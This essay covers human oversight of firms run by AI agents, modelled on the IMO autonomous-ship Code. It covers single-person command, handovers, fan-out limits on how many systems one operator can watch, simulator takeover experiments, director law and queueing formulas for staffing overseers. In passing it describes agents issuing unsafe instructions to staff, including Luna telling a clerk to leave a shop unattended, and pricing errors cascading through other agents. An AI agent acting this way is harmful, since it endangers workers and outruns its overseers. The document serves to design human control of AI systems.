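Article 14 does not apply yet either. It was due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the amendment postpones sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 14 and 26. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation.

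### Taking over from hundreds of agents

It is realistic to require people to take over a crewless ship because navigating was already a job for a few people. If the software fails, a qualified officer with a working data link can do what officers did before. The work of a large group of AI agents may always have required more than a few people, in which case a few overseers could not realistically be expected to take it over.

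Suppose the example firm runs 200 agents and each makes one routine decision every five minutes, for a total of 2,400 decisions an hour. If a person needed only one minute for each, the firm would need 40 people to keep up. A firm that kept 40 people on standby in case the agents failed would save little by using agents. If taking over means doing the same work at the same speed, the firm cannot meet the requirement in paragraph 8.7.2 with two overseers.

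Two people can still take over a smaller operation. They can freeze prices at the last level they checked, sell only what is in the warehouse, pay only the invoices due that day and tell customers that replies will be slow. The IMO also allows for suspending operations in an emergency if necessary. The table's emergency column follows this idea, since nearly every entry is something one person can do for the whole firm at once.

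This is a weaker standard than the Code's, because the outcome of the task suffers. Whether that is acceptable depends on who bears the loss. If the example firm closes its web shop for a night, it loses sales and a few garages wait for parts. A firm whose agents schedule ambulances or balance a power grid would endanger people by switching to a slow manual service. It needs either enough staff to do the essential work by hand or a second, independent system.

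The same reasoning limits how much a firm should hand to its agents. For every function, someone should be able to say what reduced version the people on duty could run, and for how long. If nobody can, the function is more than the people on duty can oversee, and adding one more person to the shift is unlikely to help.

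## Putting one human in command

Suppose the example firm's pricing agents go wrong while two overseers are on duty, one who knows the parts trade and one who knows the software. The parts expert wants to close the web shop, but the programmer wants to keep it open and restore yesterday's version of the agents. Every minute they spend arguing costs 200 euros. On a ship, one person, the master, has the final say, and the IMO kept that rule for ships with nobody aboard.

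### The master of an empty ship

The Code calls for a human master who is responsible for safe operation at all times, even if software makes all the decisions about course and speed. The master should be able to intervene when necessary and should receive alerts at all times, although other operators will handle many of them. IMO allows several masters to take turns during one voyage, but only one may be responsible at any time.

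Governments settled the main principle in April 2023, when a joint working group of IMO's safety, legal and facilitation committees agreed that a ship should have a human master at any level of autonomy, and that the master might not need to be on board. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) records both points.

Under the adopted Code, the master should be on board whenever anyone else is. One Sea, an industry association for autonomous shipping, questioned this rule in a paper for the safety committee's June 2025 session, but IMO did not support its proposal. The committee had already agreed that people aboard need a master with them, both for their safety and so that the master can exercise the authority to overrule others. One delegation objected that the rule would limit the kinds of ship that companies could try out. The rule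 also means that a company that wants two technicians to travel on an otherwise empty ship has to send a master with them.

In *MASS*, an article for the Nautical Institute, Captain Elsayed defends the rule by arguing that masters regularly refuse to leave port in bad weather partly because they want to stay alive, and that a master in an office does not face the same danger. Elsayed adds that help may be far away on the open sea, and would consider exceptions near the coast, where rescuers are close. The argument about self-preservation is plausible, but fear can also make people decide badly. Elsayed offers no measurements and says that the subject needs more research.

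Like a master ashore, the overseer of an AI-run firm is seldom endangered by the agents' decisions, but the people who carry them out may be. If agents tell warehouse staff to stack pallets higher or drivers to take a longer shift, someone on site needs the authority to refuse. The clerk in Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, who ignores Luna's instruction to leave the shop floor unattended, has taken that authority, but a firm would do better to grant it in writing.

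### Handing over command

A conventional master lives on the ship and remains in command while asleep, a short walk from the bridge. A master ashore goes home at the end of a shift, so command must pass to someone else, perhaps several times a day. In the joint working group's 2024 discussions, some worried that frequent changes of master would make it hard for anyone to do the job properly. The IMO report notes that such changes are common on ferries, but a ferry usually repeats the same short crossing, so a new master has less to catch up on.

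The Code covers transfers of command to a remote operations centre, within a centre, and between centres. Before taking responsibility, the new master needs enough time, resources and procedures to become fully familiar with the ship and the centre and to gain situational awareness. IMO defines situational awareness as perceiving the surroundings and the state of the ship's systems, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Remote operators taking over a watch should get the same preparation.

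The German draft of March 2025, which the Council of the EU circulated, required only that the new master be familiar with the ship and the centre. IMO's addition matters because a master can become familiar with a ship weeks in advance but can learn what it is currently doing only at the handover.

Some handovers happen without warning. If attackers compromise a remote operations centre, the ship should enter a fallback state until it has a secure connection again, or another control location should take over if there is one. The ship's security plan should state where control will pass. The fallback state gives the next master time to understand the situation.

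The example firm has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its four cases an hour take 12 minutes each, or 48 minutes in total. If one overseer handles them all, about four handovers in five will interrupt a case. The person leaving should finish or explain that case, and should also mention anything not in the queue, such as a supplier who sounded odd on the phone or a limit the agents keep reaching.

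If the handover happens during a pricing error and the incoming overseer needs ten minutes to understand it, the delay costs 2,000 euros. Freezing prices first would be cheaper. The two overseers should then record the minute command changed hands, because otherwise each may believe the other was in charge.

### One master for several ships

Moving the master ashore can increase the number of masters a ship needs. If each of ten ships has its own master ashore at all times, and masters work eight-hour shifts, the company has to fill thirty shifts a day. Not counting cover for leave, ten masters living aboard would do the same job. Shipping companies therefore have a strong reason to want one master to command several ships.

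The IMO's joint working group supported this in principle in April 2023. It named emergencies, congested waters and sensitive environments as likely exceptions and left the details to the committees. The safety committee agreed later that year, but nobody then worked out the conditions.

By March 2025 the draft Code still had no provisions on the subject. The German draft, whose co-sponsors included the international federations of shipmasters and transport workers, proposed that IMO postpone the question until the experience-building phase. According to the text the Council of the EU circulated, IMO first had to discuss the circumstances, because they were critical to defining what a master does in routine operation and in an emergency. Until then, the draft proposed, the Code should keep the existing principles of safe manning so that an autonomous ship would be as safe as a conventional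 one. The co-sponsors also wanted to finish the chapter on time.

Shipmasters and transport workers have jobs to protect, but that does not make their argument wrong. IMO would have approved a practice without deciding what the master should do if two of the ships got into trouble at the same time.

A paper by France and others, apparently the final version of the German draft, went to the committee's session in June 2025. IMO recorded the view that the committee should explore the idea only after adopting the voluntary Code. It also recorded a more general warning against unintended barriers to new technology. The warning is the better argument against a ban, because a ban written before anyone has tried the arrangement could prevent the trials that would show whether it works.

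The adopted Code's chapter on manning limits each ship to one responsible master at a time but does not limit how many ships a master can be responsible for. In other provisions, IMO assumes that people ashore will watch several ships at once. Workstations that show alerts for more than one ship should sort them by ship, and an operator should be able to pass the alerts for selected ships to another workstation. The system should treat any abnormal condition that affects more than one ship as an alarm.

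For now, then, the decision appears to rest with each Administration when it approves a ship's minimum crew. It would also have to consider the Code's provision that dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of a ship in an emergency and keep it until the emergency is over. A master who commands five ships and spends an hour on an emergency aboard one of them can't do much for the other four. Somebody else must take command of those, and will need time to understand the situation on each. An Administration could reasonably ask who this second master would be, and how quickly they could take over, before it allows one master to command five ships.

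Experiments on how many ships one operator can watch help with only part of this question, because an overloaded operator can call the master, but the master has no one more senior to call.

The likely exceptions of 2023 also raise a practical difficulty. A company can anticipate congested waters and assign a master to one ship in time, but it can't know when an emergency will happen. Several ships may also have emergencies at once, for instance if a storm or a failed satellite link affects the whole fleet. AI-run firms are probably more prone to simultaneous emergencies than ships are. If one person oversees ten firms whose agents run on the same model, a bad update could cause trouble in all ten at once.

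### What the master can delegate

Masters have always left some of their work to others. The joint working group agreed in 2024 that a master can delegate certain tasks and functions, but not the overriding responsibility and authority. To help distinguish the two, it had asked IMO's secretariat to list what existing treaties require of a master.

The Code does not include this sorting. In June 2025 the working group on the Code ran out of time to consider whether the lack of rules on delegation was a gap. Another group discussed it that autumn, and in May 2026 the safety committee agreed that there was no need for separate provisions "at this stage", according to IMO. Besides the task allocation summary, the Code calls for clear lines of authority and leaves the rest to the company and the Administration.

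The committee was probably content with this because officers have stood watches on a master's behalf for centuries, and everyone involved knows what the master expects to hear about. An AI-run firm has no such custom, so it should write down which matters go to the person in command. That person could leave refunds, sampling and most approvals to other overseers or to agents. Three decisions seem worth keeping: closing the shop, reopening it after a serious fault, and raising the limits on what the agents may do. Reopening is easy to overlook, but an overseer who has stopped the agents will face pressure to restart them as soon as sales fall, possibly before anyone knows what went wrong.

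### Company laws that require a human director

No law requires a firm to have anything like a master on duty, but many require a human on the board. In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a human rather than another company. A private company needs only that one director, and a public company needs two.

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, goes further for corporations. Its General Corporation Law allows a board of one but requires every member to be a natural person. A Delaware limited liability company (LLC), a more flexible legal form, may instead have another company as its manager. A founder who wanted as few humans as possible in the formal structure would probably choose an LLC, though someone would still have to sign the first documents.

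India's Companies Act 2013 also allows only individuals as directors. A private company normally needs two, and at least one director must have spent 182 days or more of the year in India. The residence rule gives the authorities someone they can reach. Governments at IMO have raised a similar concern, that a flag state may find it hard to supervise a remote operations centre in another country.

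These laws require a minimum number of humans in the example firm's legal structure, which would be one if it were a British private company. That person need not know anything about parts or software, or be awake when the agents are trading. The legal minimum is therefore little help in deciding how many people should be on duty.

### One director for many companies

Neither British nor Delaware law limits how many companies one person may direct. Indian law allows a person to direct at most twenty companies at once, of which no more than ten may be public. This limit is crude, since directing twenty dormant property companies takes less work than directing one airline, but it prevents the worst cases. Shipping regulators have not yet decided whether to set a similar limit on how many ships one master may command at once.

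The worst cases involve nominee directors, who sit on a board on behalf of somebody else, often for a fee. In *Official Receiver v Vass*, reported in 1999, an English court disqualified a resident of the Channel Island of Sark who had been a director of more than 1,300 companies. Working 2,000 hours a year, split evenly, that person could have given each company about an hour and a half a year. Nobody can supervise a business in that time, and the court did not accept that a director could serve in name only and leave the rest to others.

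Nominees are legal in many countries, and some serve an ordinary purpose, such as representing an investor or meeting a residence rule. Critics usually object that they hide who really controls a company, which helps money launderers. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, wants countries to ban nominees, license them or make them disclose their status. Since 2025, Singapore has allowed people to act as nominee directors as a business only if a registered corporate service provider arranges the appointment and has judged them fit and proper.

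AI-run firms could create new demand for nominee directors. If agents do the work and the law requires one human director, the cheapest way to comply is to pay someone to fill the role. That person would be in a worse position than a traditional nominee. In Britain, a person whose instructions the directors habitually follow can count as a "shadow director" and owe duties to the company. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a director who habitually follows its advice cannot share responsibility with it. A court might hold the software's owner or supplier liable, but it would need separate grounds.

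### The master's authority and the director's

A master and a director both answer for work that others do, and courts have treated a director's delegation much as IMO treats a master's. One employee's unauthorized trading destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, and an English court later disqualified several of its former directors. In *Re Barings plc (No 5)*, the judge held that directors may delegate tasks and trust the people below them to a reasonable extent, but must still supervise them and have a continuing duty to understand the company's business well enough to do so. A court would probably not be more lenient with directors who delegated the work to software.

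Delaware's courts are more forgiving. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, directors there have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports problems to them. Shareholders who sue over poor oversight usually have to show bad faith, which is hard to prove. A director can therefore oversee AI agents poorly without being personally liable.

The two roles differ more in what their holders can do at three in the morning.

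| | Master of an autonomous ship | Director of a UK company |
|---|---|---|
| How many | One at a time | At least one; boards normally decide together |
| Qualifications | A seafarer's, plus training in remote work if ashore | None, but at least 16 years old and not disqualified |
| Ability to intervene | The ship's systems should provide it | Depends on what access the company gives |
| Final say | On the safety of the ship | On the company's business, usually as a board |
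| Position towards the owners | They may not obstruct a safety decision | Shareholders can remove a director by majority vote |
| Several at once | The Code's manning chapter sets no limit | No legal limit |

The master's protection from owners is the easiest difference to underestimate. SOLAS forbids the owner, the company or anyone else to prevent a master from making a decision the master considers necessary for safety at sea or for the marine environment. The Code directs companies to preserve this overriding authority in their safety procedures. A master who turns back in a storm may cost the owner a lot of money, and the rule exists because owners would otherwise be tempted to object.

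An overseer at an AI-run firm has no comparable protection. Employment law may protect an overseer who reports a crime, but probably not one who closes the web shop for an hour because the prices looked wrong but were right. After one or two reprimands for lost sales, most people would wait longer before acting. The firm can copy the maritime rule by stating in writing that the person in command may stop the agents on reasonable suspicion, that nobody may overrule the stop during the shift, and that a false alarm made in good faith will not count against that person. The firm would then have to accept some unnecessary closures.

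The firm also needs to plan for the director and the person in command as separate roles, even if one person sometimes fills both. Since a director is responsible at all hours but can't always be on duty, the board can appoint a commander for each shift and set the commander's powers. In the dispute over the pricing agents, it does not matter much whether the parts expert or the programmer has the final say, as long as both know who has it before the shift begins.

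### When a named person only absorbs the blame

Naming one responsible human can make a firm look better supervised than it is. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. In her comparison, this person protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who chose it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash.

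A master who has only a title would fit this description. If the screen shows that all is well until a minute before a collision, the master can do very little with the final say. The IMO tries to prevent this by calling for anyone who has to take control to have ample time and sufficient information. If a company fails to provide these, it is hard to see why the master should bear most of the blame.

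The Code also calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operations, including what people ashore did and what the software decided. Companies should keep these logs for at least 30 days and give them to accident investigators on request. In a firm, such a log would protect the overseer as well as the public. It could show that the agents first reported the pricing error at 3.40, that the overseer opened the report at 3.42 and that the button to freeze prices did not work. Without the log, the firm may be able to show only that somebody was on duty that night.

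Some governments doubt that looking for a person at fault will be enough. IMO reports that during the May 2026 session, one of them wanted the Code's preamble to stress liability, including possible strict liability for highly autonomous ships. Under strict liability, whoever the law designates, such as the owner, pays for the damage even if nobody made a mistake. The preamble that IMO adopted does not mention strict liability. The idea is attractive for an AI-run firm because the people who profit from having few overseers would pay for the damage when there were too few.

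A firm can check its arrangement by asking the named person a few questions. When did you last stop the agents or refuse something they proposed? Could you do it now, from where you are? Who could overrule you? How many other firms are you responsible for right now? If someone has held the post for a year and never refused anything, the agents may be very good, but it is at least as likely that the person just approves whatever they propose.

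## How many ships one operator can supervise

The IMO has not decided how many ships one master may command. Researchers can separately test how many ships one person can watch without missing something. Roboticists devised a formula for this in the early 2000s, and a European project later planned for six ships per operator. A few simulator experiments have compared one ship with three or six. Norway's best-documented shore centre has so far progressed to a trial with three ships, which still have crews.

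### The fan-out model

Roboticists use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can operate at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, relate it to two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. The formula is:

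fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a ship can sail unattended for 45 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of an operator's time. The fan-out is (45 + 5) / 5, or ten ships. The operator spends five minutes on each ship in turn, without a break, and finishes with the tenth after 50 minutes, just as the first ship's 45 minutes run out.

Doubling the neglect time to 90 minutes would raise the result to 19 ships, and so would halving the interaction time to two and a half minutes. A better screen can therefore increase the number of ships one operator can supervise as much as a better autopilot can.

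Interaction time is hard to observe because a person who is looking at one ship may be thinking about another. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead calculate it from measurements of how many robots people manage and how long each robot stays active. If each ship in the example has a 50-minute cycle but an operator can manage only five ships, each ship takes ten minutes of the operator's attention per cycle, even if the operator touches the controls for only five minutes.

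Ten ships is also a best case, because an operator who turns to a new ship first has to work out what it is doing. If that takes a minute, each visit lasts six minutes and the fan-out falls to 8.5, which in practice means eight ships.

Several ships may also need attention at the same time. If each of ten ships independently needs attention a tenth of the time, two or more will need it at once about 26% of the time. With five ships this falls to 8%, and with three to under 3%. A ship that has to wait for the operator may lose only a little time, or it may run aground. An operator with all ten ships has no spare time to catch up.

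If a storm hits the whole fleet and all ten ships need help at once, the last one waits 45 minutes. In *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues use similar measurements to predict the performance of whole robot teams, but only "under certain independence assumptions", which fail in such a storm.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common versions of the model overestimate how many robots people manage. The paper attributes this to neglect time, which mixes up how long a robot can look after itself with how long its operator believes it can. In the example, an operator who trusts each ship for only 20 minutes will go back to it every 25 minutes and manage five ships instead of ten. An operator who trusts each ship for 90 minutes can take on more, but will arrive 45 minutes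 late when one needs help. The machine's ability sets the upper limit, but an operator who misjudges that ability may manage fewer ships than the limit allows or exceed it without noticing.

More reliable machines only partly solve this problem. They have longer neglect times, so the formula allows more of them per person. But according to *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019), experiments going back to 1993 have found that people get worse at noticing failures as automation gets more reliable. An operator may therefore be most likely to miss a failure when supervising a very reliable fleet.

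### Six ships per operator in the MUNIN project

The figure of six ships comes from MUNIN, an EU-funded research project that ran from 2012 to 2015. It designed a shore control centre for cargo ships that would cross the open sea without crew. MUNIN planned for one operator per six ships, one supervisor per five operators and one centre per 100 ships, and labelled all three ratios as assumptions. Not counting captains and engineers, a full centre would have about 17 operators and four supervisors on duty, or slightly fewer than five ships per person.

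*Final Report Shore Control Centre* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes a centre where each operator would have six screens and, for each ship, a dashboard that sorts 145 items of information into nine groups. A green flag means that everything in the group is normal, a yellow flag means that the operator should take a look, and a red flag means that immediate action is needed. An operator who needs help turns to the supervisor, who can redistribute the ships or bring in the centre's captain or engineer. For precise manoeuvres, the captain and the operator go to a separate room and steer the ship from there. Near port, a team boards the ship and takes over.

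The plan let one person supervise six ships only under certain conditions. The operator was not responsible for the ships in the most crowded waters, and other people were provided for the hardest moments. Quoting the ratio without these conditions makes it look bolder than it was.

Arholm reports that each hour, MUNIN's operators were to spend five minutes actively checking each of their six ships, then half an hour passively watching them all. By the fan-out formula, an operator who only did these checks could cover twelve ships, so six would leave half of every hour free to deal with problems. That seems a sensible margin, but Arholm complains that the project did not explain where the number six or the routine came from.

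The project tested its design in simulators three times. In the first two tests, in Warnemünde, Germany, participants faced one event on one ship at a time, such as an engine fault or another vessel that failed to give way. The third, at Chalmers University in Sweden in May 2015, added simultaneous alerts from one or two ships, and radio calls as a distraction.

MacKinnon and colleagues list most of their hypotheses as "not declined", which means only that the tests gave no reason to reject them. The result for two simultaneous events was inconclusive because they had analysed too little data. Participants generally prioritised the alerts sensibly, but reported that this took a lot of concentration. The project rejected only one hypothesis, about steering ships precisely from shore, mainly because the operators had too little practice with how the ship handled.

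The tests hardly justify the final report's confidence that one person can safely monitor six ships. The report doesn't give the number of participants, some of the software was unfinished, and the researchers didn't compare six ships with four or eight. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* describes trials of another prototype, which its designers built on top of a complete ship's bridge system and tested with six people. It concludes more cautiously that the operators could still have problems even if every component was reliable.

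The open sea does give operators the big advantage of time. One of MUNIN's hypotheses was that an operator could take control and avoid another ship four nautical miles away. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each would close that distance in eight minutes.

### Takeover tests with one ferry and with three

An operator supervising a ferry on a city canal may have only seconds to react. In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (2024), Cheng, Veitch and colleagues had 32 people supervise a simulated milliAmpere2, a small autonomous passenger ferry built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim, Norway. Sixteen were licensed navigators, and the other sixteen regularly played video games.

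The ferry was programmed to stop for a boat on a collision course. In the test, stopping for one boat put the ferry in the path of a second. The second boat hit the ferry unless the participant noticed the danger, pressed a button to take control and steered clear with a joystick.

Cheng and colleagues varied four conditions besides the participants' background:

- one ferry with fewer than ten boats around it, or three ferries with fifteen boats;
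- 20 seconds or 60 seconds between the start of the danger and the collision;
- 5 minutes or 30 minutes of watching beforehand;
- an on-screen warning, or none.

With 60 seconds, everyone took over in time, whether they had one ferry or three and whether or not they got a warning. With 20 seconds, the share who took over in time was very different:

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, lighter traffic | 100% | 75% |
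| Three ferries, heavier traffic | 75% | 0% |

With three ferries, 62.5% of takeovers came too late, compared with 12.5% with one ferry, averaged over the conditions with and without a warning. Late takeovers also fell from 62.5% without a warning to 12.5% with one. In this experiment, a warning made as much difference as removing two ferries and much of the traffic.

The statistical evidence is strongest for the effect of the available time (p below 0.0001), followed by the warning (p = 0.007) and the number of ferries (p = 0.035). A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. But the people with three ferries also had busier water around them, so we can't separate the effect of more ferries from the effect of busier water. The direction of the results is more trustworthy than their exact size, because each percentage in the table is based on only a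 few trials. Cheng and colleagues also count ten collisions before a takeover, which is hard to reconcile with these percentages.

Taking over in time was not always enough. Cheng and colleagues called a takeover adequate only if both boats were still farther from the ferry than the combined length of the two vessels, roughly 15 metres. Using their model, they estimated a 69% chance of an adequate takeover when participants had 60 seconds and a 20% chance when they had 20 seconds. In three trials the ferry collided after the participant had taken control. A firm that measures only how quickly its overseers respond to an alert could miss responses that fail to fix the problem. For example, an overseer might freeze the wrong product's price within ten seconds while the original error continues.

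How long people waited beforehand had no clear effect on how fast they took over, but it did affect how well they handled the ferry. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) describe what appears to be the same experiment in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. They found that waiting affected boredom, but that this made only a minor difference to performance. Performance fell when people supervised three vessels, had little time or lacked the decision support system. A half-hour wait is short, though. An overseer at the example firm might sit through six quiet hours of a night shift before the pricing agents make a serious mistake, and this experiment provides little evidence about how well people respond after that long.

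The navigators and the gamers performed about the same. The task was to notice a boat and steer around it with a joystick, which draws on only a small part of what a navigator knows, so the result may not contradict the maritime view that remote operators need a seafarer's training.

### Six vessels in a Dutch simulator

For the master's thesis that criticised MUNIN, Arholm also ran an experiment at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. Thirteen men, including students, seafarers and staff from a port's traffic control, watched one, three or six simulated cargo ships, six being MUNIN's number. Each did four half-hour sessions, three of which contained an incident: another vessel that broke the traffic rules, one that suddenly appeared on the chart, or a rudder failure. The system had no audible alarms because Arholm did not want the participants to rely on them.

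People supervising more ships reported more work and less awareness of what was going on. The number of ships accounted for about half of the variation in both ratings (an eta squared of 0.51 for workload and 0.47 for awareness). The difference was statistically significant only between one ship and six, but most of the change came between one and three. The average workload rating rose from 1.80 with one ship to 2.58 with three, but only to 2.66 with six.

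Participants took on average 37 seconds to react when supervising one ship, 25 with three and 52 with six, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The groups also did not differ significantly in how close they let other vessels come. With four or five people in each group, only a very large effect would have shown up, so the study is not evidence that one person can safely supervise six ships.

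Too little work can also reduce attention, so a second or third ship might help to keep an operator awake. Cheng and colleagues suggest giving operators suitable activities during quiet periods. The extra work might explain the quick reactions of the people with three ships, but neither experiment was large enough to find the best number. An extra ship is also a risky way to keep someone alert if it may need help at the wrong moment.

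Arholm's more useful finding for an AI-run firm is that participants who felt more aware of the situation also thought they had done better. But in the incident where Arholm compared these ratings with distance from the other vessels, the participants who felt more aware did not keep significantly farther away. To find out whether overseers can cope with more agents, a manager has to give them a fault to find, because asking them only reveals how they feel about it.

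### One engineer for three crewed ships

Massterly, a joint venture of the Norwegian companies Kongsberg Maritime and Wilhelmsen, runs a remote operations centre in Horten, Norway. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, which relays the company's account, Massterly was approved to handle one vessel from shore in July 2025 and two vessels per operator in October. In February 2026 it finished internal tests and began a trial with three vessels. They are the electric container ship Yara Birkeland and two electric barges, Marit and Therese, which carry goods for the grocery company ASKO. The programme for a June 2026 conference session, Advanced Maritime Technology Expo's *Shepherding the Fleet* (2026), still listed the start of that trial as the latest step.

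In the trial, one person oversees three ships, half as many as in MUNIN, but does a different job. Kongsberg explains that the trial moves the chief engineer's work ashore, and that this work already consisted largely of monitoring automation and control systems. During the first shift with three vessels, the technician ashore worked with bridge crews on board.

Yara Birkeland started with a crew of five and later had three, and Kongsberg expected to reduce the crew to two when the technician moved ashore. Therese had two people on its bridge during the trial. If Marit also has two, the three ships will need six people aboard and one ashore, or seven in all, compared with nine if each ship carried a technician. Saving two people is worthwhile, but it is far from having one person run all three ships.

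In the same article, Kongsberg says Roger Holm, Massterly's chief operating officer, has three autonomous vessels to oversee from the centre and can take over and steer if necessary. This does not mean one person has replaced three crews. All these figures come from the companies that sell the service and the technology, though the classification society DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority oversee the testing.

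Massterly's gradual expansion is worth copying, even if its ratio of ships to operators isn't. It spent about three months with one vessel before moving to two, and about four more before trying three. A firm could likewise add to an overseer's responsibilities one function at a time.

### From ships to AI agents

For AI agents, the fan-out formula can give a very large number. If the example firm again runs 200 agents, and together they refer four cases an hour, each agent refers a case about once every 50 hours. Each case takes the overseer 12 minutes, or 0.2 hours, so the fan-out is 50 / 0.2, or 250 agents. By this measure, one overseer could supervise another 50.

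But a firm can change the number of agents without changing the amount of work. If it spread the same work over 400 agents, each would refer a case every 100 hours and the fan-out would double to 500, while the overseer would still get four cases an hour. Ships per operator is a more stable measure, because a shipping company cannot turn one ship into two by changing a setting. A firm should therefore count cases, or decisions above a certain value, per overseer instead of agents.

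The 50-hour figure is also doubtful as a neglect time, because it measures how long an agent works before it asks for help, not how long before it needs help. No agent reports the example firm's pricing error, so the overseer is in the same position as the ferry operators who got no warning. A firm can find the real neglect time only by checking agents that have not asked for help, and the formula leaves out the time this checking takes.

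The biggest difference is that agents affect each other. If one ferry breaks down, the other two normally carry on as before. But if a pricing agent offers the 40-euro brake disc for 4 euros, orders surge, a purchasing agent buys 500 more discs to meet the demand, and a payments agent pays the supplier. The last two agents acted correctly on the information they had. The overseer may receive three seemingly unrelated alerts, or only one about an unusually large purchase, and has to trace the problem to a price that someone else may be responsible for watching. Splitting the agents evenly between two overseers could make this harder.

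Ships also have positions, so an operator can see on a chart where they all are, which two are getting close and which is nearest to the rocks. Agents have no equivalent unless the firm builds one, such as a screen showing each product's price, the stock on order and the money paid out in the past hour. The brake disc would stand out in all three columns.

Several findings from the ship experiments probably carry over to supervising AI agents, because they are about how people work. Early warnings help, especially when time is short. Each switch to a new problem takes time, and someone fully occupied with routine cases has no time left for an emergency.

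The firm may do better to divide the work by what it affects than by the number of agents. One overseer could take everything to do with brakes, from prices to supplier payments, and another everything to do with engines. Each would then have a good chance of seeing both an error and its consequences. But both would need a mix of skills that few people have.

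## Calculating how many people are needed

An AI-run firm can't work out how many people it needs by dividing its number of agents by a fixed ratio. It has to calculate this from how often something needs a person, how long that takes and how long it can wait. Shipping has a procedure for this and telephone companies have had a formula for more than a century. The example firm can use both.

### What the company proposes and the government weighs

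IMO resolution A.1047(27), which contains the 2011 principles of safe manning, sets out the procedure. It replaced versions from 1999 and 2003, according to IMO's *Principles of minimum Safe Manning*. As on the Isle of Man, the company proposes a crew and the Administration decides whether that crew could do the work, considering factors such as how automated the ship is, how often it calls at ports and how many hours its crew may legally work.

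The Luxembourg Maritime Administration's *Minimum Safe Manning Document*, which explains the rules to shipping companies, requires enough crew for "all reasonably foreseeable circumstances". These include navigation and routine maintenance, as well as unexpected accidents and spills.

Companies have to plan for the busiest hour as well. IMO's guidelines call for enough people to meet peak workloads, taking account of hours of duty and rest. One of the Nautical Institute's examples is a cargo ship that has to moor safely in bad weather. Most of a long voyage is spent on the open sea, so a crew sized for the average hour would be too small to moor the ship.

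The Code keeps this procedure and adds to it. The company should consider fallback states and emergencies. Degraded states count as part of normal operation, so the crew also has to be able to cope when some systems aren't working properly. The manning document should address each mode of operation, take the task allocation summary into account, and allow for enough hours of rest. A remote operations centre needs enough qualified operators to cover every watch.

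Germany's *Development of a Goal-Based Instrument for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2025), the draft behind the Code's chapter on manning, would have required companies to allow for a poor data link when setting the number of people, and to consider whether too many systems and screens overburden the operators. The adopted chapter contains neither provision, though other parts of the Code cover similar ground. The point about screens applies directly to firms, because an overseer who has to open five programs to check one invoice will take longer over every case.

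### One document per ship, one plan per centre

Each ship has its own manning document, even when one centre runs several ships, and this leaves a loophole. If a centre runs three ships and each document calls for one navigator ashore, the company could list the same navigator on all three, and each document would look fine by itself.

IMO closes the loophole with a master plan, which sets out how the centre covers its watches and other tasks. Every Administration that has issued one of the documents should approve the plan. If the three ships fly three different flags, three governments will review the same plan. The company should also keep records to show that it had the people it promised.

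Adding a ship can require a company to reconsider how many people it needs. The Code gives the example of a centre whose operators are approved to control one ship. If the company adds a second, it may have to review the assumptions behind that approval.

AI-run firms will need something like a master plan as soon as they hire outside contractors for oversight. A contractor could promise ten firms that a qualified overseer will be on duty all night, then employ one person to cover all ten. A client should therefore ask to see the contractor's whole roster, including the posts its staff fill for other clients.

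### How long a case waits for an overseer

For the example firm's four cases an hour at 12 minutes each, the calculation needs four symbols:

- λ (lambda) is the number of cases that arrive per hour, here 4.
- μ (mu) is the number of cases one overseer can finish per hour, here 60 / 12 = 5.
- c is the number of overseers on duty.
- a is the workload, λ / μ = 0.8.

The cases therefore take up 0.8 of one person's continuous attention, leaving 12 minutes to spare every hour. One overseer would be enough if a case arrived exactly every 15 minutes. But if cases arrive at random, some will come while the overseer is busy, and the spare minutes will often fall when no case is waiting.

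The standard model assumes that cases arrive at random and independently of each other, and that overseers take them in order. It also assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which many cases are short and a few are very long. With one overseer, the mean wait before anyone opens a case is:

a / (μ − λ) = 0.8 / (5 − 4) = 0.8 hours, or 48 minutes

With more overseers, the firm first needs P, the chance that a new case finds all of them busy. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang published the formula in 1917 for telephone exchanges:

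P = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + B), where B = (aᶜ / c!) × c / (c − a)

For two overseers, B is 0.32 × 2 / 1.2, or about 0.533, and P is 0.533 / (1 + 0.8 + 0.533), or about 23%. The mean wait is P / (cμ − λ), which is 0.229 / (10 − 4) hours, or 2.3 minutes. The chance of waiting longer than t hours is P × e^(−(cμ − λ)t), which is about 8% for ten minutes (t = 1/6).

The table gives the results for four cases an hour and for eight. The last column, which the next part explains, shows how many people the firm has to employ.

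| Overseers on duty | Mean wait, 4 cases an hour | Over 10 minutes | Mean wait, 8 cases an hour | Over 10 minutes | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 min | 68% | grows without limit | nearly all | 5.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 min | 8% | 21 min | 51% | 11.3 |
| 3 | 17 sec | under 1% | 2.3 min | 9% | 17.0 |
| 4 | 2 sec | under 0.1% | 27 sec | 1% | 22.7 |

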